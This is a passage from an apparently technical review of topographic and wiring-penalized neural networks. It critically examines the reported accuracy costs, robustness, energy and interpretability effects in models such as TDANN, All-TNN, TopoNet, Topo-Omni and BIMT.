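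Training used 4,364 videos. The task loss trained the network to reproduce captions written by the original model, and the spatial loss was the same kind as the TDANN's. Topo-Omni answered 43.8% of the questions correctly on OmniBench, a test that combines images, sounds and text. The same model trained without the spatial loss scored 43.7%, and the original scored 43.4%. Predictions of brain responses to photographs were also practically unchanged.

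The researchers conclude that topography need not reduce performance. But because the inverse undoes W, the network could lower the spatial loss through W alone, without changing what it computes. That would make it much easier to preserve performance than in a TDANN, whose units have to change their responses. Training W with everything else frozen would show how much of the map only rearranges existing features, as a self-organizing map fitted to a trained network does.

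Topo-Omni developed clusters for faces, scenes, objects, bodies, written words, speech and voices. The responses of its face units to ten kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.88 with those of the human face area. The correlation was 0.69 for speech and a non-significant 0.38 for bodies. These response profiles come mostly from the pretrained model, since the version without a spatial loss scored almost as high as Topo-Omni on a rank correlation averaged over regions (0.49 against 0.51). The spatial loss gathered scattered selective units into large clusters.

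The early maps were less brain-like. Preferred positions in the visual field changed smoothly across part of the sheet but did not form clear pinwheels. Neighbouring units preferred similar sound frequencies, but these did not run from low to high across the sheet as they do along the human auditory cortex.

In the language layers, the researchers found clusters that responded to meaningful sentences, difficult arithmetic and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The spatial loss improved clustering much less in these layers than it did for sights and sounds. The researchers suggest this is because they trained the sheet on video and sound but tested these layers with text.

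Suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision layers reduced face identification almost to zero but largely spared other categories. Pushing 15% of the face-selective units towards their usual response to faces made the model report a face for nearly every stimulus. The researchers chose the units by selectivity, which they could also have done in an ordinary network. The results therefore show that the units matter, but not whether their location does.

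### Testing the model's predictions in people

The researchers also used Topo-Omni to look for kinds of selectivity that nobody had described in the brain. They used fMRI recordings of 83 people watching 49 short video clips in 13 scanning runs, and cut the clips into two-second segments. A separate model grouped the segments by meaning, and activity on Topo-Omni's sheet determined when to stop dividing the groups, which resulted in 14 groups. For each group, the researchers tested whether any part of the cortex responded more to its segments than to those in all the other groups.

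They report three networks. One responded to faces, as expected, but was not exactly in the usual face area. The other two responded to animals and to natural landscapes, both mainly in the right prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Each result passed a correction for testing about 82,000 points on the cortex, but the researchers applied this correction within each group, not across all 14.

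All 135 animal segments, about four and a half minutes of footage, came from one nature film, and all 105 landscape segments came from one mountain-biking video. The prefrontal responses could therefore reflect the music, editing, mood or lack of conversation as easily as the animals or scenery. With 83 viewers in the study, other people would probably respond to these two videos in the same way, but other videos of animals or landscapes might not have the same effect.

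Topo-Omni also did not predict where in the brain the responses would be, because positions on its sheet do not correspond to places in the cortex. The researchers say that a version without the spatial loss could also supply the groups. The experiment therefore tests whether an AI model can suggest useful contrasts for brain scans, and topography may have contributed little. The researchers call for new videos, new participants and experiments that disrupt the prefrontal regions. Comparing many animal films with equally varied films of other things would be a good start.

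## What does topography cost in performance, and what does it give back?

Adding a spatial term makes most vision models less accurate, with reported drops ranging from about one percentage point to 41%. Much of this spread arises because some researchers trained the same network with and without the spatial term, while others compared networks that also differed in architecture or training objective.

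### Accuracy with and without a map

"Points" in the table are percentage points. Where a paper gives only a percentage drop, the table repeats it.

| Model | Architecture, training and data | Strength | Accuracy without spatial term | Accuracy with it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDANN | ResNet-18, self-supervised, ImageNet | α = 0.25 | 48.5% | 43.9% | 4.6 points |
| All-TNN | Six layers with separate weights, labels, ecoset | α = 1 | 36.9% | 34.5% | 2.4 points |
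| All-TNN | Same | α = 10 | 36.9% | 36.0% | 0.9 points |
| All-TNN | Same | α = 100 | 36.9% | 35.8% | 1.1 points |
| Local lateral connectivity | ResNet-18, labels, ImageNet | – | – | – | 41% |
| Self-organizing map, most active filter wins | ResNet-18, labels, ImageNet | Map learning rate 0.08–0.1 at the start | – | – | 27% |
| Self-organizing map, credit-based | Same | Same | – | – | 11% |
| TopoNet, 8 mapped layers | ResNet-18, labels, ImageNet | – | – | – | 3% |
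| TopoNet, 19 mapped layers | Same | – | – | – | 7% |
| TopoNet, strongest setting | Same | τ = 50 | – | – | 25% |

The TDANN comparison is fair because the two versions differ only in the spatial loss. Every run with the loss scored below every run without it, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. However, Margalit and colleagues chose α to match the brain rather than to preserve accuracy. The 4.6-point drop therefore comes from a brain-like map, and a weaker map might reduce accuracy less.

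The TDANN loses 9.5% in accuracy compared with its own control, but Dehghani and colleagues put the drop at 26%. A ResNet-18 trained on labels usually classifies about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, 26 points more than the TDANN, so they seem to have compared a self-supervised topographic network with an ordinary network trained on labels. Most of the gap probably comes from the training objective. The same problem may affect their statement that earlier topographic models lose 15–37% of their accuracy, since 26 points is 37% of 70.

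Self-supervision doesn't always lower accuracy this much. In *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning*, Sander and Hasson (2026) found that the two kinds of training gave similar accuracy but different maps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

The All-TNN needs two controls because it adds a smoothness loss and also gives up the shared filters of a convolutional network. Lu and colleagues' convolutional network with the same number of units reached 43.2% accuracy on ecoset. Giving each location its own weights, without any smoothness loss, lowered this to 36.9%. At an α of 10, the All-TNN is about seven points less accurate than the convolutional network, but the smoothness loss accounts for only about one of those points.

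A self-supervised All-TNN reached 41.0%, also at an α of 10. Lu and colleagues point out that this training altered the photographs much more heavily, so the improvement may have little to do with the self-supervised objective. Cropping shows the same object in many places, which should particularly help a network that has to learn each feature separately at every location.

The 41% for local lateral connectivity is harder to attribute to a topographic map. That model averages each unit's activity with its neighbours' every time it runs, so its drop includes the effect of the changed computation. The two self-organizing maps run exactly like an ordinary ResNet-18 once training ends. They differ from each other only in how training chooses the winning filter, so comparing their 27% and 11% is a fair test of that choice.

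TopoNets lose more accuracy when more of their layers have a map. When Deb and colleagues trained one with maps in only eight places, as in the TDANN, accuracy fell by 3%. With maps in all 19 convolutional layers of the network's main blocks, it fell by 7%. They report a 6% drop for the TDANN, which matches neither 4.6 points nor 9.5%, so differences of one or two percent between papers mean little.

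They also trained a larger network, ResNet-50, with a weak spatial loss (τ of 1), and it was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18. A ResNet-50 normally beats a ResNet-18 by several points, so even this weak loss seems to have removed most of the larger network's advantage. In the vision transformer that Ranka and colleagues trained on fewer categories, the largest drop in accuracy was only 1.6 points.

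### Why similar neighbours cost accuracy

Units that respond alike tell the next layer much the same thing. Suppose n units have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Their effective dimensionality, the measure of how varied a layer's responses are, is then:

effective dimensionality = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

Nine independent units have nine dimensions. If every pair has a correlation ρ of 0.2, they still have 6.8, because the formula squares ρ and weak correlations therefore have little effect. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 3 dimensions, and 0.8 leaves only 1.5. A layer with so few dimensions may be unable to represent all the distinctions the task requires.

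A weak penalty is also cheap because the task loss is nearly flat around its lowest point. For a single weight w with its best value at w₀, the task loss close to that value is roughly:

task loss ≈ lowest loss + ½h(w − w₀)²

where h measures how steeply the loss curves. If the spatial term pulls on the weight with a force of αg, the weight settles at a distance of αg/h from its best value, and the task loss rises by α²g²/2h. With g and h both equal to 1, an α of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the task loss and an α of 0.2 adds 0.02. Doubling a weak penalty therefore quadruples its cost.

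Rearranging a model's existing features can make its topographic map smoother without any loss in performance. Making the map smoother than the best arrangement allows requires changing the features themselves.

Experiments partly support this account. The older, stricter version of the TDANN's spatial loss left 6.5 dimensions, compared with 13.2 for the newer one. Margalit and colleagues found that networks trained with the newer loss were also slightly more accurate. But Deb and colleagues found no significant correlation between dimensionality and accuracy across the TopoNets and their controls, although smoother maps did have fewer dimensions. They had only about ten vision networks of two sizes, so they could easily have missed a real effect on accuracy.

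The All-TNN's accuracy dropped most with its weakest smoothness loss, so stronger topographic constraints don't always reduce accuracy more. One possible reason is overfitting, where a network learns details of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. A network with separate weights at every location is especially prone to overfitting, and a stronger smoothness loss might reduce it enough to offset part of the drop in accuracy.

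How the spatial term enters training also affects performance. Dehghani and colleagues measured whether each change made for the sake of the map helped or hindered recognition. The credit-based changes did less harm than the original rule's changes, and the network learned much faster with them.

### When a wiring penalty improves accuracy

In small recurrent networks, a spatial term can apparently raise accuracy. Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, trained four kinds:

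- plain recurrent networks
- continuous-time networks, whose activity follows a differential equation and decays towards rest
- neural ordinary differential equations, in which a small network determines how the activity changes from moment to moment
- gated recurrent units (GRUs), which learn how much of their previous state to keep

Each network had 131 recurrent units at random positions on a circle. The loss was the error plus a penalty, η Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ, where η sets the penalty's strength. This is the seRNN's penalty without the communicability factor.

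The networks were sparse, with fewer than 10% of the possible recurrent connections. Training kept the number of connections fixed but moved them around by one of three methods. The first removes the weakest connections after each pass through the data and adds new ones elsewhere. The second adds random noise to the weights and drops a connection when its weight changes sign. The third removes every connection below a threshold, which it adjusts during training. Zhang and colleagues modified all three so that a new connection was more likely to join nearby units.

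The networks had to identify handwritten digits presented one row at a time, the phases of hand gestures, and people's activities from body sensors. Across the network types and rewiring methods, networks trained with the wiring penalty were more accurate than those trained without it.

The researchers trained GRUs on the activity task with a wiring penalty, η, between 0.00001 and 0.01 to find out how much wiring could be reduced before accuracy fell. As η increased, accuracy at first rose or stayed level, then remained high over a range of values, and finally dropped. Modularity and clustering peaked near the same range and declined beyond it, so a very strong penalty damages the brain-like structure as well as the performance.

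This range measures penalty strength and doesn't translate directly into a percentage of wire saved. The number of connections never changed, so any saving had to come from making them shorter or weaker. Results from vision models don't suggest a common limit either. The Interactive Topographic Network kept its accuracy under a much stronger wiring penalty, but the TDANN became less accurate as its estimated fibres became shorter.

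The improvement in accuracy may come mostly from ordinary regularization. The datasets are small (the gestures come from seven videos), and any penalty on weights can help a network that would otherwise overfit. Zhang and colleagues report that the wiring penalty can improve on both L1 and L2 regularization. They suggest that distance narrows the search for good weights by distinguishing between otherwise equivalent solutions. But their method also changes where new connections grow, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement. Training some networks with only the penalty and others with only the distance-based rewiring would separate the two effects.

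Zhang and colleagues also removed one module at a time from trained GRUs. In networks with the wiring penalty, the damage varied more between activities and between modules, which they interpret as specialization. Module size may be a simpler explanation. Networks trained without the penalty divided into more modules, so removing one takes out fewer units, which should do less damage and leave less room for the damage to vary. Removing equal-sized groups of units from both kinds of network would be a fairer test.

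In a last experiment, they gave GRUs the neuron positions and number of connections of two animals, *C. elegans* and the larva of the sea squirt *Ciona intestinalis*. The distribution of connection lengths came closest to the animal's at intermediate values of η, where accuracy was still high. The high accuracy is more informative than the resemblance, some of which is expected at an intermediate value because a weak penalty leaves connections too long and a strong one makes them too short.

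### Does redundancy protect against noise?

If several units carry the same signal, random errors in their connections can partly cancel out. Truong and Hasson (2025) tested this in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through weight similarity*, using small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Only the layer just before the output had a map, a grid of 121 units. One spatial loss penalized the distance between the weights of immediate neighbours, and the other penalized low correlation between neighbours' responses. Truong and Hasson trained ten networks at each of six strengths for each loss.

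Weak penalties had little effect on accuracy, and the weakest weight penalty improved it slightly on digits. At moderate strengths, accuracy fell by up to 3%. The topographic networks were also slightly less well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

Truong and Hasson then added random noise to the connections between the mapped layer and the output. On digits, networks trained for similar weights lost 5–10% of their accuracy, while those trained for similar responses lost 10–20%. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained for similar responses again lost about twice as much. Networks trained with the weight penalty also lost less accuracy than those trained with no penalty.

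Some of this protection could come from a change in scale. The weight penalty uses ordinary distance, so a network can lower it by shrinking all the weights into the mapped layer. This shrinks the units' outputs, so the network needs larger output weights to compensate. For example, an output of 2 with a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the answer, as does an output of 1 with a weight of 1. But adding 0.1 to the weight changes the contribution by 0.2 in the first case and by only 0.1 in the second. Unless the noise was adjusted to the size of the weights, a network could become more robust this way without any useful redundancy. Penalizing low correlations doesn't encourage this shrinking, because it leaves correlations unchanged.

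Averaging over neighbouring units helps little against noise in the image, because units with similar weights receive the same disturbed image and make similar errors. The results for this kind of noise were weaker. Networks trained on digits with the weight penalty generally coped better with noisy images than those trained with the response penalty, but on CIFAR-10 this was true only when there was a lot of noise. Networks with the weight penalty kept about as much of their accuracy as ordinary networks, or more, only at the strongest penalty.

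The comparison also does not show that smoothing weights is generally better than smoothing responses. The response penalty did not produce a smooth map. Its loss covered only immediate neighbours, and the network lowered it by making some pairs of units almost identical while others remained unrelated. The TDANN compares units over a wider area and does produce smooth maps, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would tolerate noise.

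### Pruning, shrinking and damage

Deb and colleagues tested two ways of making a trained TopoNet smaller. The first, pruning, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. They found that ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and GPT-Neo all lost less performance from pruning when trained with TopoLoss, and concluded that topography makes the weights sparser. But a TopoNet at the strongest setting starts out 25% behind an ordinary network, so the ordinary network could lose more to pruning and still be more accurate.

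The second method shrinks the cortical sheet by replacing groups of neighbouring units with fewer units. It worked only for the transformers, and convolutional networks lost all their accuracy. In GPT-Neo, removing 80% of the weights in the mapped layers shrank the whole model by 19%, from 125.6 million weights to 102.3 million. Models with strong topography largely kept their performance.

This tolerance follows closely from the training loss, because the blurred copy that TopoLoss compares with each sheet keeps only one value in nine. The test kept one in five, a milder reduction than the one the network had trained for. A more useful test would compare a shrunken TopoNet with an ordinary network trained from the start with equally small layers. If the TopoNet performed no better, the same reduction would have been possible without topography.

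Lu and colleagues got a less favourable result when they switched off a quarter of the units. An All-TNN with an α of 10 kept 81% of its accuracy when the units came from uniform areas and 28% when they came from varied ones. Without the smoothness loss, the same network kept 69% and 87%, respectively. The map therefore helps identify which units are safer to remove, but it did not make the network more robust overall.

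### Energy, computation and training time

Lu and colleagues also estimated how much energy their networks would use if they were made of biological neurons, by adding up the signals the units receive and the activity they send out. Compared with the version without a smoothness loss, the All-TNN used 36% less energy at an α of 10 and 63% less at an α of 100, with accuracy about one point lower. The convolutional network used roughly ten times as much energy as the version without the smoothness loss, but that difference comes from the architecture rather than the map.

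These savings would not reduce the energy used by an ordinary computer, which performs the same multiplications whether a signal is strong or weak. The estimate also depends on the scale of each layer's outputs. In many networks, halving a layer's outputs and doubling the weights that receive them would lower the estimated energy without changing the answer.

The same limitation applies to sparse wiring. Zhang and colleagues removed connections by multiplying a full table of weights by a table of ones and zeros, so the missing connections still use memory and computation unless special software or hardware skips them.

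Training costs vary much more between designs:

- The TDANN requires training the network twice, with a long series of position swaps in between.
- The All-TNN stores separate weights for every place in the image. For an earlier version, Lu and colleagues trained each network for 600 passes through ecoset, and had the resources for only two control networks without the smoothness loss, compared with ten All-TNNs.
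- Credit-based self-organizing maps require an extra update of every filter at each training step, but no extra computation afterwards.
- TopoLoss takes a few lines of code. Deb and colleagues report an overhead of 1–2% in preliminary tests, apparently meaning training time.

A plain distance penalty also takes little computation, since it adds only one multiplication per connection. The seRNN's communicability factor takes much more, because training has to recompute the exponential of the whole weight matrix. With standard methods, that calculation takes about eight times as long when the number of units doubles. The computing time is trivial for 100 units but would be a serious burden for layers with many thousands.

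Researchers must also find a suitable penalty strength, usually by training a series of networks. This is a minor inconvenience for small networks, but even a second training run may be too expensive for very large ones.

### The largest networks tested

| Finding | Largest network tested | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy cost in vision, with a matched control | ResNet-50, about 26 million weights | ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs |
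| Better tolerance of pruning | GPT-Neo, about 125 million weights | Wikipedia |
| Better tolerance of shrinking | NanoGPT, about 125 million weights | 10 billion tokens of web text |
| Lower estimated energy use | All-TNN, six mapped layers | ecoset, 1.5 million photographs |
| Better tolerance of noise | Small convolutional network, 121 mapped units | CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images |
| Higher accuracy from a wiring penalty in recurrent networks | GRU with 279 recurrent units | Recordings from body sensors |

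Deb and colleagues also trained a vision transformer with about 88 million weights, but only with TopoLoss, so its results don't directly measure how much topography reduces performance.

The largest language models with published sizes have around a trillion weights, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-Neo or NanoGPT, and train on more than a thousand times as much text as NanoGPT did. Topo-Omni is closer in size, with about three billion weights, and its spatial loss reduced accuracy almost not at all. But Topo-Omni started from a model that had already learned its tasks, so it does not show how much a map would reduce performance in a model of that size trained from scratch.

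Limited evidence suggests that the performance loss from topography does not grow with more training data. When Deb and colleagues trained NanoGPT on between one and ten billion tokens, the gap between topographic and ordinary versions on a grammar test did not seem to widen. They expect no difficulty in applying TopoLoss to larger models, but leave this to future work.

Larger networks might lose less performance from topography, because they have more units to spare for redundancy. But a model trained on vast amounts of text may already use most of its dimensions, in which case making neighbouring units alike would remove some it needs. Training topographic and ordinary networks at several sizes, with the penalty tuned separately at each size, would show which effect is stronger.

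## Does a wiring penalty make small networks readable?

A network is readable to the extent that someone who has studied its weights can predict how it will respond to new inputs, or change one behaviour without disrupting the others. A tidy diagram helps with this but isn't enough. A few researchers have penalized long connections in small networks specifically to make them readable, and some checked their interpretations by removing or altering parts of the network.

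### Moving useful units to better places

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) to make networks easier to read. They worked mostly with feedforward networks, placing each layer's units evenly along a line and stacking the lines. A connection's length is the horizontal distance between its units plus the gap between the layers. BIMT penalizes strength times length, like the seRNN but without the communicability factor, and adds a small penalty on the units' biases. If the lines had no width, every connection would be equally long and the penalty would be plain L1. In the experiments with formulas, the lines were 2 wide and 0.1 apart. A connection straight up to the next layer is therefore 0.1 long, while one between opposite ends of adjacent layers is about 2.1 long and has a penalty about 21 times as high for the same weight.

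Training in small steps can leave a useful unit far from the units it connects to. For example, a hidden unit on the far right might get its input from the far left and send its output back there, while an unused hidden unit on the left could do the same computation with very little wire. The unused unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both close to zero, and strengthening either one alone has almost no effect on the network's answer. The task loss therefore gives both weights almost no gradient, and the wiring penalty pushes them back to zero. The computation stays on the right, even though moving it to the left would lower the total loss.

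BIMT gets around this by swapping the positions of units, as *Growing Brains* later did in recurrent networks. Every 200 training steps, the program ranks the units in each layer by the total strength of their connections. It takes the strongest few (six per layer for the formulas, 30 for larger tasks), tries each one in every other position in its layer, and makes the swap that reduces the wiring penalty most. If the unit on the right has one incoming and one outgoing connection, each with a weight of 1 and a length of 1.7, a swap that puts it directly in line with the two units it connects to cuts those connections' part of the penalty from 3.4 to 0.2.

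Liu and colleagues trained networks to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ to see what each ingredient adds. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network with no clear modules. Adding either distance or swaps made the drawing clearer, and adding both visibly split the network into two parallel modules. The modular network's test error was lower than with L1 alone, though higher than with no penalty. When the researchers deleted the weakest weights, networks trained with distance but no swaps held up as well as those trained with the full method. In this example, the swaps seem to have improved the layout more than they reduced the number of weights the network needed.

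### Reading a formula off the drawing

One of the test problems has four inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)

y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

After training with BIMT, the drawn network has two separate parts, one leading from x₂ and x₄ to y₁ and the other from x₁ and x₃ to y₂. Someone who hasn't seen the formulas could tell from the drawing that changing x₁ will not affect y₁. In an ordinary network, every input has a path to every output, so reaching the same conclusion would take many test runs.

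So few strong weights remain that Liu and colleagues could write out the calculation by hand. The network squares a number roughly like this:

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84 σ(1.53x), where σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the units' nonlinear function. The right-hand side is 0.98 when x is 1 and 0.83 when x is −1. If the rounded coefficients are accurate, a reader can predict without running the network that it will treat 1 and −1 differently, although their squares are the same. This is a gain in readability, because nobody designed the error and a reader could not infer it from the task's formula.

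The drawings can also show intermediate results. For the formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), only one unit in the third hidden layer stayed active, and its activity closely followed the quantity under the square root.

These are favourable cases, because the researchers knew the formulas and could recognize the right answer. The drawings also include every weight, and each line's thickness shows the weight's strength relative to the strongest weight in its layer. Weak connections are drawn too thin to see, so a reader has to assume that their combined effect is negligible.

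Liu and colleagues describe the loss of performance as modest or absent. On handwritten digits, BIMT lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 98.0%. But on two of the three formula problems, it made the error roughly 8 and 11 times as high, though still small in absolute terms.

On harder problems, a clear drawing of a network can suggest the wrong explanation. One network learned to add numbers modulo 59, and its drawing had three parallel modules. Removing one of them cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. These large drops suggest that the answer needs a contribution from all three modules, which the drawing alone doesn't show. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to a majority vote that corrects errors, but if three voters usually agree, losing one should change few results.

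In another task, the network had to combine two reorderings of four objects. Nine of the units that represent each reordering stayed active, which matches a mathematical theory of such networks in which a 3 by 3 table represents each reordering. But in an appendix, the best linear formula Liu and colleagues found for turning the theory's nine numbers into the network's nine still left an error of 56%. The theory is therefore at best an incomplete explanation of the network, even though it predicts the right number of units.

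An interpretation of one network may not apply to another. When the researchers changed the clock network's starting weights by random amounts of about a millionth, the modules mostly stayed in place, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output were quite different.

### Modules for separate directions

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which actions to take. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and played three simple games. In the first, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys on a 4 by 4 grid. In the second, it had to reach a goal on a 4 by 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third was a three-dimensional version of the second. The inputs gave the positions of objects relative to the agent.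 The agent received a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so its average return equals its success rate.

They changed the penalty to

λ Σ log((dᵢⱼ − 0.95)|wᵢⱼ| + 1)

Adjacent layers are a distance of 1 apart, so subtracting 0.95 gives the shortest connections a very small penalty. Because of the logarithm, the penalty is lower for a few strong weights than for many weak ones. If the distance factor is 1, two weights of 1 add 1.39 to the sum, while one weight of 2 adds only 1.10. An L1 penalty would be the same in both cases. The researchers introduced the penalty after the network had begun to learn, moved units as in BIMT, deleted the weakest weights and then trained the network further without the penalty.

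In the finished networks, the inputs for left-right position lay next to the actions for moving left and right, and the same was true of the other axes. Soligo and colleagues also wrote a program to find the modules, so that they didn't have to identify them by eye. It starts from the Louvain algorithm, a standard method that shifts units between groups to raise modularity (Q). Used alone, Louvain tends to split a layered network's modules into pieces, because connections run only between adjacent layers. It also handles inputs that feed many units poorly. The new version sets the inputs aside, groups the other units, and attaches each input to the group it connects to most strongly. It then merges neighbouring groups as long as a combined score rises.

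Half of the score is isolation, the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside the module, and half is agreement, how well the modules match groups of units whose activity rises and falls together. Merging raised average isolation by 16.8% and agreement by 33.7% compared with the standard algorithm. Some improvement was inevitable because the program chooses its merges to raise these two measures. A stronger test is to interfere with the modules it finds.

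Soligo and colleagues disabled one module at a time by setting all its parameters to −50, then ran the network for 10,000 games.

| Network | Disabled module | Share of moves on its axis, before | After | Success rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles, λ = 0.06 | Forward/back | 36.1% | 6.3% | 77% | 40% |
| 3D obstacles, λ = 0.06 | Left/right | 42.6% | 6.2% | 77% | 45% |
| 3D obstacles, λ = 0.06 | Up/down | 21.3% | 6.0% | 77% | 53% |
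| Keys, λ = 0.12 | Up/down | 51.0% | 2.4% | 94% | 35% |
| Keys, λ = 0.12 | Left/right | 49.0% | 3.0% | 94% | 39% |
| Keys, λ = 0.02 | Up/down | 50.1% | 4.8% | 99% | 40% |
| Keys, λ = 0.02 | Left/right | 49.9% | 28.0% | 99% | 16% |

They highlight an 83% cut in forward and backward moves in the 3D game and a 95% cut in up and down moves in the key game. The cut for the 3D game's up/down module was smaller, at about 72%. In the less regularized key network, the cuts were 91% for one module and 42% for the other (44% by the figures in the table).

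These cuts are less impressive than they look because the modules include output units. Setting an output unit's parameters to a large negative number should suppress its action whatever the rest of the module does, so the experiment partly shows which actions the program had assigned to each module. Reversing the sign of a module's parameters is more informative because it doesn't simply suppress the outputs. In the strongly regularized key network, up and down moves originally ended in success 37 times for every failure. With the signs of the up/down module reversed, they ended in failure 103 times for every success, as expected if the module controls the direction and the reversal makes it produce the wrong one.

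It is less clear whether the remaining modules still work well. Soligo and colleagues point out that the share of moves ending in failure in the obstacle games did not rise after they disabled a module. But the damaged agent made many more moves per game, so its failures were spread over more moves. For the 3D network without its forward/back module, the published figures imply about 25 moves per game instead of fewer than three. Its failure rate per game rose from 23% to 60%. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since an agent that can hardly move along one axis cannot reach most goals. In the less regularized key network, up and down moves each had a success rate of only 0.3% after the left/right module was disabled, so the two modules can hardly have been independent.

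At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, average returns were 11.4% lower in the flat obstacle game, 12.5% lower in the 3D game and 0.8% lower in the key game. Training took 17% longer, mostly because of the penalty calculation, but the final networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters. The 0.8% drop in the key game applies to networks with a λ of about 0.02. At that strength, the example network gave the uneven cuts of 91% and 42%. The clean separation came from a network with a λ of 0.12, whose success rate was 94% instead of 99%. The 95% and 0.8% figures therefore come from different penalty strengths and can't be combined into one result.

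Soligo and colleagues also trained networks without distance, without relocation (their version of swapping), or without either. Among networks with similar returns, distance and relocation each made modules more isolated, but these effects shrank as the penalty grew. The researchers suspect that strong pressure to be sparse separates the pathways wherever the units are. Only distance made modules in the wiring better match groups of units that were active together, and this advantage grew with the penalty. Distance also left networks less sparse for a given return, but relocation offset this effect.

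Their most practical result came from a network that played the video game Pong. It formed a single module, since the paddle moves along only one axis. The researchers read the sparse network and saw that it depended heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent always follows the ball, so its position can stand in for the ball's, but the researchers predicted that a network relying on it could fail against an opponent with another strategy. Others had already found this flaw in Pong players. The researchers removed that input and retrained the network, with little loss in score. With only one module, the network's readability may owe more to sparsity than to layout.

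### A search for circuits in a digit classifier

If a wiring penalty sorts a network into modules, automated methods might also find the parts responsible for a behaviour more easily. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits, using activation patching. This method runs the network on two inputs, such as an 8 and a 3, and copies one unit's activity from the first run into the second. If the output for the 3 moves towards the output for the 8, the unit probably matters for telling them apart. The units with the largest effects form a circuit, a small part of the network that should be able to do the task alone.

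Nainani looked for a circuit that detects circles, using the pairs 8 and 3, and 6 and 5, and for a circuit that detects straight lines, using other pairs such as 4 and 9. The table gives the gap between the circuit's output and the whole network's (smaller is better), with 95% intervals, and the time the search took.

| Training | Gap, circles | Gap, straight lines | Search time, circles | Search time, straight lines |
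|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 95.4 s | 86.5 s |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 94.3 s | 86.1 s |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 94.8 s | 86.9 s |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 94.3 s | 86.5 s |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 93.8 s | 84.5 s |

BIMT made finding circuits less than 3% faster in every comparison, a negligible gain, although Nainani concludes that it significantly improves both the speed of the search and the quality of the circuits. Nainani attributes the speed-up to the smaller search space in sparse networks, but the search took only about 2% longer on the network with no penalty than on the BIMT network. For straight lines, the difference in quality between BIMT and plain L1 is 0.05, far inside the intervals. Only the circle result clearly favours BIMT, whose circuit classified 97.0% of the test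 images correctly, compared with 96.1% for the L1 circuit.

Even the circle result is weakly supported. Each method had only one trained network, and the intervals come from repeatedly drawing 500 images for that network. They measure how much the result depends on the images, but not how much it would change with another training run, which matters because BIMT networks can turn out differently after tiny changes to their starting weights. The label "circle" is also a guess, since the units that separate 8 from 3 may respond to any stroke that the two digits do not share. Testing the same circuit on a 0 or a 9 would help show whether it responds to circles specifically.

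Swapping made training much slower and raised its memory use by about half. Soligo and colleagues found that relocation added little overhead and the penalty added more, so the overhead probably depends on the implementation.

### Sparsity without positions

Plain L1 accounts for 86% of the improvement from no penalty to BIMT in Nainani's circle test and 99% in the straight-line test. These figures come from single networks, but they agree with Soligo and colleagues' finding that weighting the penalty by distance adds little isolation when the penalty is strong.

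Some of the readability that geometry adds comes just from a tidier diagram, which anyone can get by rearranging the units of a trained L1 network to shorten its lines. The distance penalty adds more than this only if it changes the weights in a useful way. To test this, researchers could rearrange L1 networks after training, show them to people alongside BIMT networks of equal accuracy, and ask them to predict the effect of changing an input or removing a unit. None of the three studies did this, though Soligo and colleagues suggest user studies as future work.

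In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with L1 as the only penalty. The networks had three hidden layers of 300 units, and the units had no positions. They learned five calculations with two binary numbers a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). After training, the researchers removed each weight in turn and measured how much worse each calculation became. They then removed all but the weights that mattered most for one calculation.

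Without L1, this selection kept about a quarter of the weights, and accuracy on the selected calculation was still imperfect. With a fairly strong L1 penalty, far fewer weights nearly matched the full network's accuracy on that calculation, while accuracy on the others was worse. An L2 penalty had a much weaker effect. The deepest layer specialized most. On a scale where higher values mean that weights matter for fewer calculations, its median score was 0.28 without L1 and 0.88 with it, over 30 training runs each. The first layer remained largely shared between calculations.

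Shi and colleagues also connected some of these parts in a new way and, without retraining, reproduced a combined calculation that the network had learned. Their networks are therefore readable in the sense that one can take parts out and reuse them. But finding the parts required testing individual weights. A reader could not have spotted them in a drawing of hundreds of scattered units, though a layout might help. L1 is also not always enough to separate tasks, as Qian and colleagues' simplest network showed.

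### Transformers with almost no weights

The most detailed explanations so far of how a trained network works come from language models whose units have no positions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, ending with about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. As a result, each unit is connected to only a few others.

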